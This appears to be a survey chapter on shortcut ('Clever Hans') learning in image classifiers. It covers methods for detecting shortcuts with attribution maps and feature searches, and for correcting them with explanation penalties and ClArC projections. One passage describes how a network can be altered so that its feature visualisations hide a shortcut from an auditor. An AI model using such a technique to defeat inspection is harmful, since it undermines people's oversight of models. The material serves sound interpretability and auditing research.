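L = D − W

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one for each map, that L simply multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If there are four maps, with the first linked only to the second and the third only to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate group.

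Groups in real data are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second value still points to two groups. The second eigenvector is roughly 1, 0.9, −0.9, −1, so the sign of each number shows which group the map belongs to. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which makes sets of different sizes comparable.)

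### The copyright tag and the blue border

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises local edge patterns as a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to that list. They were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier.

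About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, and the Fisher-vector classifier relied on it. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer labelled it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the convolutional network, whose attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider.

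SpRAy divided the Fisher-vector classifier's maps for "horse" into four groups. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted the hurdles at riding competitions. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. But the researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

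Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the models. The Fisher-vector classifier summarizes different regions of the picture separately, so it can easily learn a rule about one corner. The convolutional network had already learned about zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet's much larger and more varied collection, so it had good features for horses before it saw any tags.

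SpRAy revealed an unknown shortcut in the convolutional network for the class "aeroplane". The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. For a plane in a clear sky, this produced solid blue bands. In one small group of maps, the bands were among the most important parts of the picture. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps by hand.

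To check the finding, they filled the same space in other ways. Mirrored image content, random colours and random noise all lowered the average score for "aeroplane" on pictures of planes, with noise lowering it most. Noise might lower the score for many classes, so this result alone is weak evidence. But plain sky-blue bands raised the "aeroplane" score of pictures that contained no plane, as expected if the network treated an empty blue border as a sign of a plane. Most of the network's maps for this class concentrated on the plane itself, so the border was not its main cue.

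SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it is best at finding cues that keep appearing in the same place. The tag probably formed two groups because its position depended on the shape of the photograph. A cue that can appear anywhere, such as a bird feeder, might not form a group at all. A cue present in every image of a class would not form one either, because there would be no second group to separate it from.

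*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets by drawing the eigenvectors as a two-dimensional map for people to explore. Delzer and Bender illustrate the method with handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were coloured red. The attribution maps for "0" formed two groups, one for colour and one for shape. This example is close to an ideal case, and a later section covers cases where SpRAy failed in Delzer and Bender's comparison.

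### Searching all of ImageNet

Another approach examines the network's features instead of its attribution maps. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used the 2,048 units in the layer just before the class scores of a ResNet-50. They chose an adversarially trained network because people can more easily recognise what its units respond to. For each class, they ranked the units by their average contribution to the class score (average activation times the unit's weight for that class) and kept the top five.

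Five online workers then judged whether each of these features was part of the object, a separate object or the background. They were shown the photographs that activated the feature most, with the important areas highlighted. Of 1,160 features in 232 classes, the workers judged 160 not to be part of the object, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five of the class's features not to be part of the object.

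These judgements describe the adversarially trained network. To find out whether ordinary networks also used the features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted areas and measured the loss of accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of their pictures of drakes correctly. Noise on the water or another feature outside the bird lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a feature of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. They found similar patterns when they made the total amount of noise about equal, so the size of the noisy area does not explain the result.

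The drake was an extreme case. For 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some feature outside the object lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. On average, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on features outside the object as from noise on features of the object.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard by calling a feature harmful only if it can trigger the class when the object is absent. A network may reasonably use a feeder as context to become more confident that it sees a hummingbird, but the feeder is a harmful feature if the network also answers "hummingbird" when the feeder is empty.

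Neuhaus and colleagues also ranked features differently, looking for combinations of units whose contributions varied most within a class. Ranking by average contribution favours features that most pictures of a class share, so it can miss a cue that appears in only some of them. One combination for "hummingbird" responded to feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training photographs. The five top-ranked units in Singla and Feizi's network had not revealed this cue.

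For each combination, an algorithm started from a plain grey image and changed it to strengthen the combination as much as possible. If the result showed a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feature was probably harmful. One researcher examined ten combinations for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked those marked harmful.

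| Search | Features examined | Features judged a problem | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi, 232 classes | 1,160 | 160 | 93 (40%) |
| The same approach, all 1,000 classes | 5,000 | 630 | 357 (36%) |
| Neuhaus and colleagues, all 1,000 classes | 10,000 | 322 | 233 (23%) |

The second row comes from Neuhaus and colleagues' account of the earlier work. The totals depend heavily on the criteria. The first two rows include features outside the object, while the third includes only those that seemed able to trigger the class alone. Singla and Feizi also chose many of their 232 classes because networks did especially well or badly on them. None of the searches can rule out shortcuts in the remaining classes.

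Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks classified feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. Three of the four had ordinary training, so the problem was not specific to the adversarially trained network used in the search.

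One test covered 100 of the features, using 75 photographs of each that did not show the class object. It measured how well a network could tell these photographs from real pictures of the class. A network that ignored the feature should have an AUC close to 1. A large ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had an average AUC of 0.803. The average rose to 0.910 when the network was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that also has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus.

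These figures do not measure how often an empty feeder causes a mistake, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of their four networks misclassified it. The collection is more useful for comparing networks than for estimating an error rate.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

An attribution map can help find a flaw only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down to the input, and computing a new map at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

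Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each rectifier on the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a picture by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way. Pictures from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

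When a network's layers were randomised, the signs in maps made by multiplying gradients by pixel values changed almost at once. But the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, because the picture itself is one of the factors. A researcher who sees that outline could wrongly conclude that the network recognises birds by their shape. The same concern applies to one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives the same result as this multiplication under certain conditions.

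Later work narrowed this criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that backpropagate gradients without modifying them did respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the images. In a photograph of one object on a plain background, there is little else to highlight, so maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike even if the method works.

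That second paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The 2018 result still holds for the images Adebayo and colleagues used, but it does not prove that guided backpropagation never carries information about the network. Passing either test also does not prove that a map is accurate.

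### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation would alert someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to only one class. To check whether a network used the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and as clean if fewer than 10% did.

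Attribution maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images containing it. But maps from clean networks often highlighted it too. On the hand X-rays, the researchers compared the clean network's maps with an ideal map showing only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, depending on the method. So a highlighted tag is not enough to show that a network relies on it.

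If an image did not contain the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it, perhaps because a map can highlight the background without showing that the blur is what matters.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Each saw either no explanation or one of three kinds:

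- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.
- Concept testing uses a *concept direction*, a direction in a layer's activations along which a given concept, such as stripes, becomes stronger. It measures whether moving in that direction raises the score of a class.
- Influence ranking lists the training images that had the most effect on an answer.

The table gives the median recommendation.

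| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept testing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the network that used a shortcut until participants were warned, and even then only those who saw concept tests did. Concept testing has an advantage here because someone chooses the concepts in advance, and a test for the right concept almost reveals the shortcut. This also means that concept testing cannot find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

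However, SmoothGrad and concept tests seem to have made people who had no warning slightly more doubtful of the shortcut network, though not doubtful enough to reject it. Those who saw one of these explanations gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3 and the clean one a median of 4, while those who saw no explanation gave both a median of 4.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes comparing kinds of explanation by how much each differs between a network with a shortcut and one without. This can identify promising methods in the laboratory. But a person may not notice a difference that a measurement can detect, and someone checking a real network usually has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with.

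### Feature visualisations can mislead

Pictures generated to activate a unit, like those of the dumbbells, can mislead in a different way, because they show what produces the strongest response, which may be unlike anything the unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by altering a network so that the picture for a "feather" unit could show a doughnut.

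Their circuit uses a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a generated picture. This is an easy distinction, because generated pictures start as noise and never look natural. Let F be the activation of the feather unit, D that of a doughnut unit, and k a very large number. With negative results replaced by zero, the new unit computes

output = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

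For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and the output is F. For a generated picture, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the output is D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a picture generated to activate it as strongly as possible will show a doughnut.

When Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of an Inception network, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. Someone with control over a network could therefore hide a shortcut from an auditor who relied on such pictures.

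Most networks have not been sabotaged, so the researchers also examined an ordinary Inception network. They compared the activations caused by photographs of a class with those caused by the generated picture for the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only in the last third. The network thus processes a generated dumbbell largely differently from a photographed one, though it classifies both as "dumbbell".

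Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, the images that activate it most and least cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image will activate it strongly or weakly. Knowing the highest point of a function reveals little about its value elsewhere. The images may still be informative in practice.

They recommend using such pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Neuhaus and colleagues largely do this, using generated pictures to identify the feeder as a possible shortcut and then real photographs to test it. Their adversarially trained network may give more dependable pictures than the ordinary network Geirhos and colleagues examined, but neither study tested this.

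### Testing the suspected cue

A sound diagnosis therefore needs a controlled change, like Pfungst's with the horse. Removing the suspected cue tests whether the network needs it, and adding the cue tests whether it alone produces the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the copyright tag. Singla and Feizi only damaged cues, so their results show that the ResNet-50 often needed something around the drake, but not that water alone would make it answer "drake".

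A few striking images are weaker evidence of a shortcut than a count of how often the cue changes the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues set a good example in 2022, when they planted shortcuts, added each cue to many images and counted how many answers switched. Such tests also need a control, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays.

Comparing photographs that happen to contain a cue with photographs that don't is no substitute for editing the cue out, because the photographs may also differ in other ways. Both the Fisher-vector classifier and the convolutional network did better on horse photographs that included a hurdle, but a horse behind a hurdle is also usually in mid-jump and facing the camera. The attribution maps suggest that the convolutional network used the horse and the rider's knees, while the Fisher-vector classifier used the hurdle.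 Editing the hurdles out of the photographs would test this directly.

The hummingbird case has a similar gap. The network can label a photograph of an empty feeder "hummingbird", but this does not establish which part of the feeder is responsible. Many of the other photographs that triggered the label showed red flowers, and feeders often have parts that imitate flowers. Recolouring those parts, and recolouring another part of the feeder as a control, would help show whether the network responds to feeders or to anything that resembles a red flower.

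## Can a network be corrected through its explanations?

Ordinary training includes no way to tell a network not to use a shortcut, even one that a controlled test has confirmed. One way to add such an instruction is to penalise the network during training when its attribution map highlights the wrong part of an image. Another is to find and remove the direction in a layer's activations that represents the shortcut. Both approaches need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, and some methods also need its position. People can supply these labels by hand or take them from the groups that SpRAy produces.

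### Penalising gradients in the wrong place

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked for a mask with each training image that marks the pixels that should not matter. Training then minimises

loss = classification error + λ × Σ (A × g)²

For each pixel, A is 1 if the mask marks it as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g is the gradient of the network's output at that pixel. The sum runs over all pixels in all images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If g is 3 for a pixel in a copyright tag and 2 for a pixel in the horse, only the tag adds to the loss, by 9λ. (The full loss also includes a small standard penalty on large weights.)

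The penalty reduces gradients in irrelevant areas but isn't designed to increase them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and it can rightly be small when the network is far from changing its answer.

For g, they used the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, because it worked best. One reason may be that a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself would almost vanish for the images where the shortcut makes the network most confident. If a network with two classes is 99% sure of its answer, the gradient of its probability is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, times the gradient of the underlying score. With summed log probabilities, the factor is 0.98.

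To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A small, fully connected network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the penalty was applied with masks marking the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

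It is hard to choose λ in the standard way, by comparing accuracy on held-out images, because those images usually contain the same shortcut and a network that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. In their test, a value ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a much larger one kept the network from learning from the labels, so its accuracy fell to chance.

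Masks on only some of the training images can be enough to correct a network. In a test with tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify, masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set, made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some of the images with masks.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version without human masks. They trained one network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits. Repeating the process eventually produced networks that used the squares again, so a person still has to choose among the results.

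### Coloured patches on skin images

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) applied a penalty to a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. In a public collection of skin images, about half of the images of harmless lesions show a colourful patch, such as a plaster, while none of the images of cancers do. The researchers found the patches automatically by searching for areas whose colour differed greatly from light skin, a rule that would need changing for darker skin.

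Their penalty uses contextual decomposition instead of gradients. This method follows an image forward through the network and splits each class score into the part that comes from a chosen set of pixels and the part that comes from the rest. When the chosen pixels are a patch, training penalises the first part. This takes less memory than penalising gradients and can also target combinations of pixels.

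The researchers used a VGG-16 and trained only its fully connected layers. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty improved the AUC on images without patches by 0.02, and leaving the patched images out of training improved it by 0.01. The gradient penalty did serious harm, although memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try few settings. The collection has no pictures of a cancer next to a patch, so neither column covers this most dangerous case, which could be tested by pasting patches next to cancers.

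The two penalties also differ when the shortcut is colour, which a mask cannot mark because it has no position. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in the training set and inverted the colours in the test set. An ordinary convolutional network classified the digits by colour, so its test accuracy was 0.2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. Contextual decomposition raised it to 31.0% by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. On the digits with grey squares, where the shortcut has a position, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, and contextual decomposition raised it to 97.2%.

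### A plant classifier that used the background

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) puts a person in the training loop. The network selects an image, classifies it and produces an attribution map. The person can correct the classification, the map or both, and training continues with the corrections. The most interesting case is a correct classification with a wrong map.

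One test of this used discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. A convolutional network classified 99% of them correctly from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths. That accuracy seemed too high for such a difficult task. The network's Grad-CAM maps for infected discs highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

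A plant biologist supplied one general rule, that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. The masks therefore only had to separate leaf from background. The researchers applied the gradient penalty at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM maps come from. After training, the maps highlighted only leaf tissue, and often the spots on it. Accuracy fell to 95%, as expected when a network stops using a cue that still helps classify the test images.

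The correction was less successful with ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and some maps still highlighted the background, whatever settings the researchers tried. A penalty can discourage the use of a bad cue, but the network needs a good one to replace it. The hyperspectral network could switch to wavelengths outside the visible range that distinguish diseased tissue, which the colour images did not include.

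### Boxes instead of outlines

Drawing an exact outline around every object is expensive. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used rectangular boxes instead. A box around a bird also contains some sky, so a loss that asks the map to fill the box evenly would teach the network to use the sky. Their alternative, the Energy loss, rewards only the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box:

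share = positive attribution inside the box / positive attribution in the whole image

If 6 of the map's 10 units of positive attribution are inside the box, the share is 0.6, wherever in the box they are. The network can therefore concentrate its attribution on the bird.

The boxes could be few and rough. On PASCAL VOC, the benchmark with 20 kinds of object, boxes on 25 images, 1% of the training images, raised the share by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes up to 50% too large gave almost the same results as accurate ones.

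Rao and colleagues generally found a trade-off between the share inside the boxes and classification performance, although some networks improved on both. This makes sense because an object's surroundings help the network classify test photographs from the same source. The type of network also mattered. When they penalised maps at the pixel level, the best share for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. A B-cos ResNet-50, which produces its own attribution maps, reached 71.7%, with an F1 score of 79.4%.

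### Changing the map but not the behaviour

A network's explanation map can improve while the network behaves as before. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* raises this objection to penalties on explanations, citing earlier work in which researchers altered networks so that their maps could show almost anything while their predictions stayed the same. The manipulation was deliberate, but training with a penalty also rewards any change that improves the map, even one that leaves the predictions the same.

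A simple function shows how this could happen with gradients. Let b be the brightness of a copyright tag, from 0 to 1, and suppose the network adds this amount to its score for "horse":

max(0, 10b) − max(0, 10b − 1)

Two rectifiers can compute it. With no tag, b is 0 and the result is 0. With a bright tag, b is 1 and the result is 10 − 9 = 1. Dimming the tag slightly, to 0.9, still gives 9 − 8 = 1. The gradient at the tag and the penalty are therefore both zero, although removing the tag would lower the score by 1.

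Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 participants a simulated classifier of tiny black-and-white images. It gave everyone the same answers, but its explanations settled on the correct rule for some participants and on a wrong rule for others. Participants trusted the classifier less when the explanations were wrong, even when its answers were right. A correction that improves only the explanations could therefore win back trust that the network doesn't deserve.

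To answer the objection, one can change the shortcut in the test images and see whether the predictions change. The test on digits with random grey squares does this, and it shows that the penalty changed the network's behaviour. Schramowski and colleagues had no sugar beet images without the telltale agar, so they replaced the agar in the test images with a uniform colour.

| Replacement for the agar | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
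|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better in both cases, so its behaviour had changed too. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since it was 6 points with one colour and 32 with the other.

Schramowski and colleagues also penalised the network for using the copyright tag on horse photographs, but the evidence that this worked is weaker. The maps stopped highlighting the tag, and accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. The network could have lost a useful cue, or the penalty term could have made training harder.

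Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a bird on its matching background, so the labels fit both classifying the bird and classifying the background. They trained a B-cos network on both tasks, with bounding boxes around the bird in 1% of the images. The loss rewarded attribution inside the boxes for the bird task and outside them for the background task. With the Energy loss, accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% in the bird task and from 56.6% to 62.8% in the background task.

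Without guidance, the two tasks are identical, so their starting figures add up to 100%. The network called 43.4% of these pictures "waterbird", following the bird, and the rest "landbird", following the background. Guidance towards the bird raised the share that followed the bird to 56.1%, and guidance towards the background lowered it to 37.2%. The images and labels were the same, so the 19-point difference came from the boxes, which changed the network's predictions as well as its maps. But 56.1% is only slightly better than guessing between two classes.

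### Finding the direction of a shortcut

A mask doesn't help with a shortcut that affects every pixel, such as overall brightness. A concept direction can represent such a shortcut because it describes a change in a layer's activations rather than an area of the image. To estimate the direction, researchers collect images with and without the shortcut and record the activations that each image produces in a chosen layer.

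The original approach trains a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier finds a flat boundary between the sets, and the direction v is perpendicular to that boundary. A newer approach uses the covariance between the activations and the labels:

v = Σ (a − average a) × (t − average t)

Here a is the list of activations for an image, and t is 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. Each entry of v measures how strongly one unit's activation varies with the presence of the shortcut. Dividing v by its length scales it to length 1.

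*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) explains why a classifier's weights can differ from the direction in which a shortcut changes the activations. The classifier is trained to separate examples with the shortcut from those without it, and it may use units unrelated to the shortcut to cancel out noise. Suppose one unit has the activation d, which reflects the lighting, and a second has d + t, where t is the shortcut's contribution. Adding the shortcut changes only the second unit, so the true direction is (0, 1). But subtracting the first unit from the second detects the shortcut best, because it leaves exactly t. The classifier's weights are therefore (−1, 1), 45° from the true direction. If the lighting is unrelated to the shortcut, the covariance between activation and shortcut is zero for the first unit and positive for the second, which gives the correct direction.

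Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured the difference by planting shortcuts in images, so that they could observe how the activations changed. They compared each method's direction with the observed change by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. In a VGG-16, the covariance directions scored over 0.9, and those from linear classifiers and similar methods less than 0.6. Attribution maps for the directions did not show this gap, since they highlighted the right areas for the planted shortcuts about equally well whichever method had produced the direction.

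Covariance does not always work so well. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-18 on skin images with bright reflections. The covariance direction scored 0.62 when they computed it from pairs of images that differed only in an added reflection, and 0.47 when they used ordinary images from the dataset. The classifier's scores were 0.34 and 0.33. In ordinary images, anything that tends to accompany a reflection can also become part of the direction.

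### Removing the direction from a layer

With v scaled to length 1, the correction replaces the activations a with

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where z is the mean activation of clean images, those without the shortcut. The matrix vvᵀ picks out the part of a list of activations that lies along v, and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The formula therefore removes the part of a that lies along v and puts the clean average in its place. Later layers receive the same value along v for every image, so they can no longer use it to tell images apart. In this respect, the method goes further than a penalty on a map.

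Suppose a layer has two units, the first for a valid feature and the second for the shortcut, and v is (0, 1). If the activations are (3, 5) and the clean average is (2, 1), the correction gives (3, 1). The valid feature keeps its value of 3, and the shortcut drops from 5 to its clean average of 1.

Now suppose the estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8). The matrix I − vvᵀ becomes

| | First unit | Second unit |
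|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| Second unit | −0.48 | 0.36 |

Correcting along a wrong direction damages a valid feature and fails to remove the shortcut completely. Two images that differ only by 1 in the valid feature, a difference of (1, 0), differ by (0.64, −0.48) after the correction. The length of the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.8, and part of it has moved into the shortcut's unit, where later layers may respond to it as if it were the shortcut. A difference of (0, 1) in the shortcut becomes (−0.48, 0.36), so 60% of its length remains.

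Even a perfect estimate of the shortcut's direction can cause the same damage if that direction is not at right angles to the network's direction for a valid feature. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of hurdles in horse photographs. The direction for hurdles may overlap with the direction for stripes, which the network needs to tell horses from zebras.

### Class Artifact Compensation and its variants

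*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced the first two members of a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. There are now at least four:

- Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the shortcut to images or activations from all classes and continues training. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label, so the later layers learn to ignore it.
- Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) applies the formula above whenever the network is used, without further training.
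- Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer and colleagues, continues training with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the shortcut.
- Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), from Bareeva and colleagues, applies the projection only to images that seem to need it.

The first test of A-ClArC used handwritten digits. The researchers coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and trained networks on the data. When they coloured every test image, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, because these networks identified that digit by its colour. Further training with coloured examples of all ten digits brought accuracy back to almost the usual 99%.

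A-ClArC's results on ImageNet were mixed. Many photographs in the class "jigsaw puzzle" are covered by a pattern of puzzle pieces. When the researchers added this pattern to all test images, the accuracy of a VGG-16 fell sharply, and A-ClArC restored it to about 50%. A-ClArC made little difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but adding the watermark had hardly affected the uncorrected network.

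The best layer for the correction depended on the shortcut. The jigsaw pattern, which looks the same in every picture, was easiest to remove at the input, while mannequin heads, which appear in many positions in pictures of the class "stole", were easiest to remove in a deep layer.

P-ClArC's first test on skin images is less informative than it looks. The researchers estimated a direction, v, for coloured plasters and added it to the activations in a deep layer of a VGG-16. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and P-ClArC restored it almost to its original value. But the projection removes everything along v, so it is bound to cancel a change along v, whether or not v represents plasters. The researchers recognised this, so they used attribution maps to check what v represented. The maps did highlight the plasters, though Dreyer and colleagues later found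 that a direction can be inaccurate even when its map looks plausible.

In a test on portraits, a network that classified faces as male or female used shirt collars as a sign of a man. The researchers estimated the direction for collars from photographs of men only, and that direction seems to have included visible ears as well. P-ClArC reduced the importance of collars in pictures of men but not reliably in pictures of women, whom the correction was meant to help. It also reduced overall accuracy.

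### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC combines the two approaches of this section. Its penalty is the square of the network's sensitivity along v:

penalty = (g · v)²

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations, so g · v measures how much the output changes when the shortcut becomes slightly stronger. Training freezes the layers up to this point, because v might no longer represent the shortcut if they changed.

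With several classes, a penalty on the sum of the class scores can miss a shortcut. If the shortcut raises one score by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each class score a random sign for each image, so that such effects don't consistently cancel. They can also penalise a single class's score. In one experiment, they put timestamps on photographs of tench, and the network learned to use them. A-ClArC and P-ClArC made it worse at recognising related classes such as "digital clock", for which displayed digits are a valid cue. Penalising only the score for "tench" avoided this.

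Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on three architectures and four datasets, and the table shows three of the twelve combinations. The hidden code is a message written into the least significant digits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. The collars are a natural shortcut in celebrity portraits, where they indicate that the hair is not blond. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean test set, then accuracy on images that contain the shortcut.

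| Method | VGG-16, timestamp | EfficientNet, hidden code in skin images | VGG-16, collars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.7% / 43.5% | 84.2% / 62.9% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| Gradient penalty on pixels | 68.6% / 49.6% | 83.1% / 68.7% | 93.7% / 91.2% |
| P-ClArC | 68.3% / 62.6% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| A-ClArC | 67.7% / 60.9% | 77.7% / 72.8% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.5% / 62.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

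RR-ClArC had the best or joint best accuracy on images with the shortcut in all twelve combinations, but it lost 5.5 points on clean skin images with EfficientNet. It added about 20% to the training time of a VGG-16, compared with 73% for the gradient penalty on pixels.

P-ClArC was as good as RR-ClArC against the timestamp but made the network unusable in the other two cases. This could be because a valid feature overlaps with v, as in the two-dimensional example. The damage is hard to predict from the shortcut alone. In a ResNet-18 trained on the same portraits, P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. P-ClArC needs no training, so anyone with a labelled test set can check for such damage with little computation before using it.

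In the same comparison, one correction improved the explanation more than the behaviour. Among images with the shortcut, Dreyer and colleagues measured the share for which a stronger shortcut would raise the output. A network that ignores the shortcut should score about 0.5. After the gradient penalty on pixels, the VGG-16 with the timestamp came close, at 0.55, yet the timestamp still lowered its accuracy from 68.6% to 49.6%. The score depends only on whether each effect is positive or negative, so large effects in both directions can balance out.

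Delzer and Bender include P-ClArC and RR-ClArC in their 2026 comparison, which a later section covers.

### Correcting only when necessary

P-ClArC changes the activations for every image, including those without the shortcut. R-ClArC first runs the network normally and checks a condition. If the condition holds, it reruns the later layers with the projection applied. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer.

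The condition for applying a correction can be that the network has predicted a class associated with the shortcut. For example, the correction for hurdles would apply when the network predicts "horse" but not when it predicts "zebra", so it could still use stripes to recognize zebras. Other possible conditions are that a separate detector has found the shortcut in the image, or that an attribution map shows that the network used it. A doctor could also decide case by case. If there are several shortcuts, the method removes only those that meet the condition.

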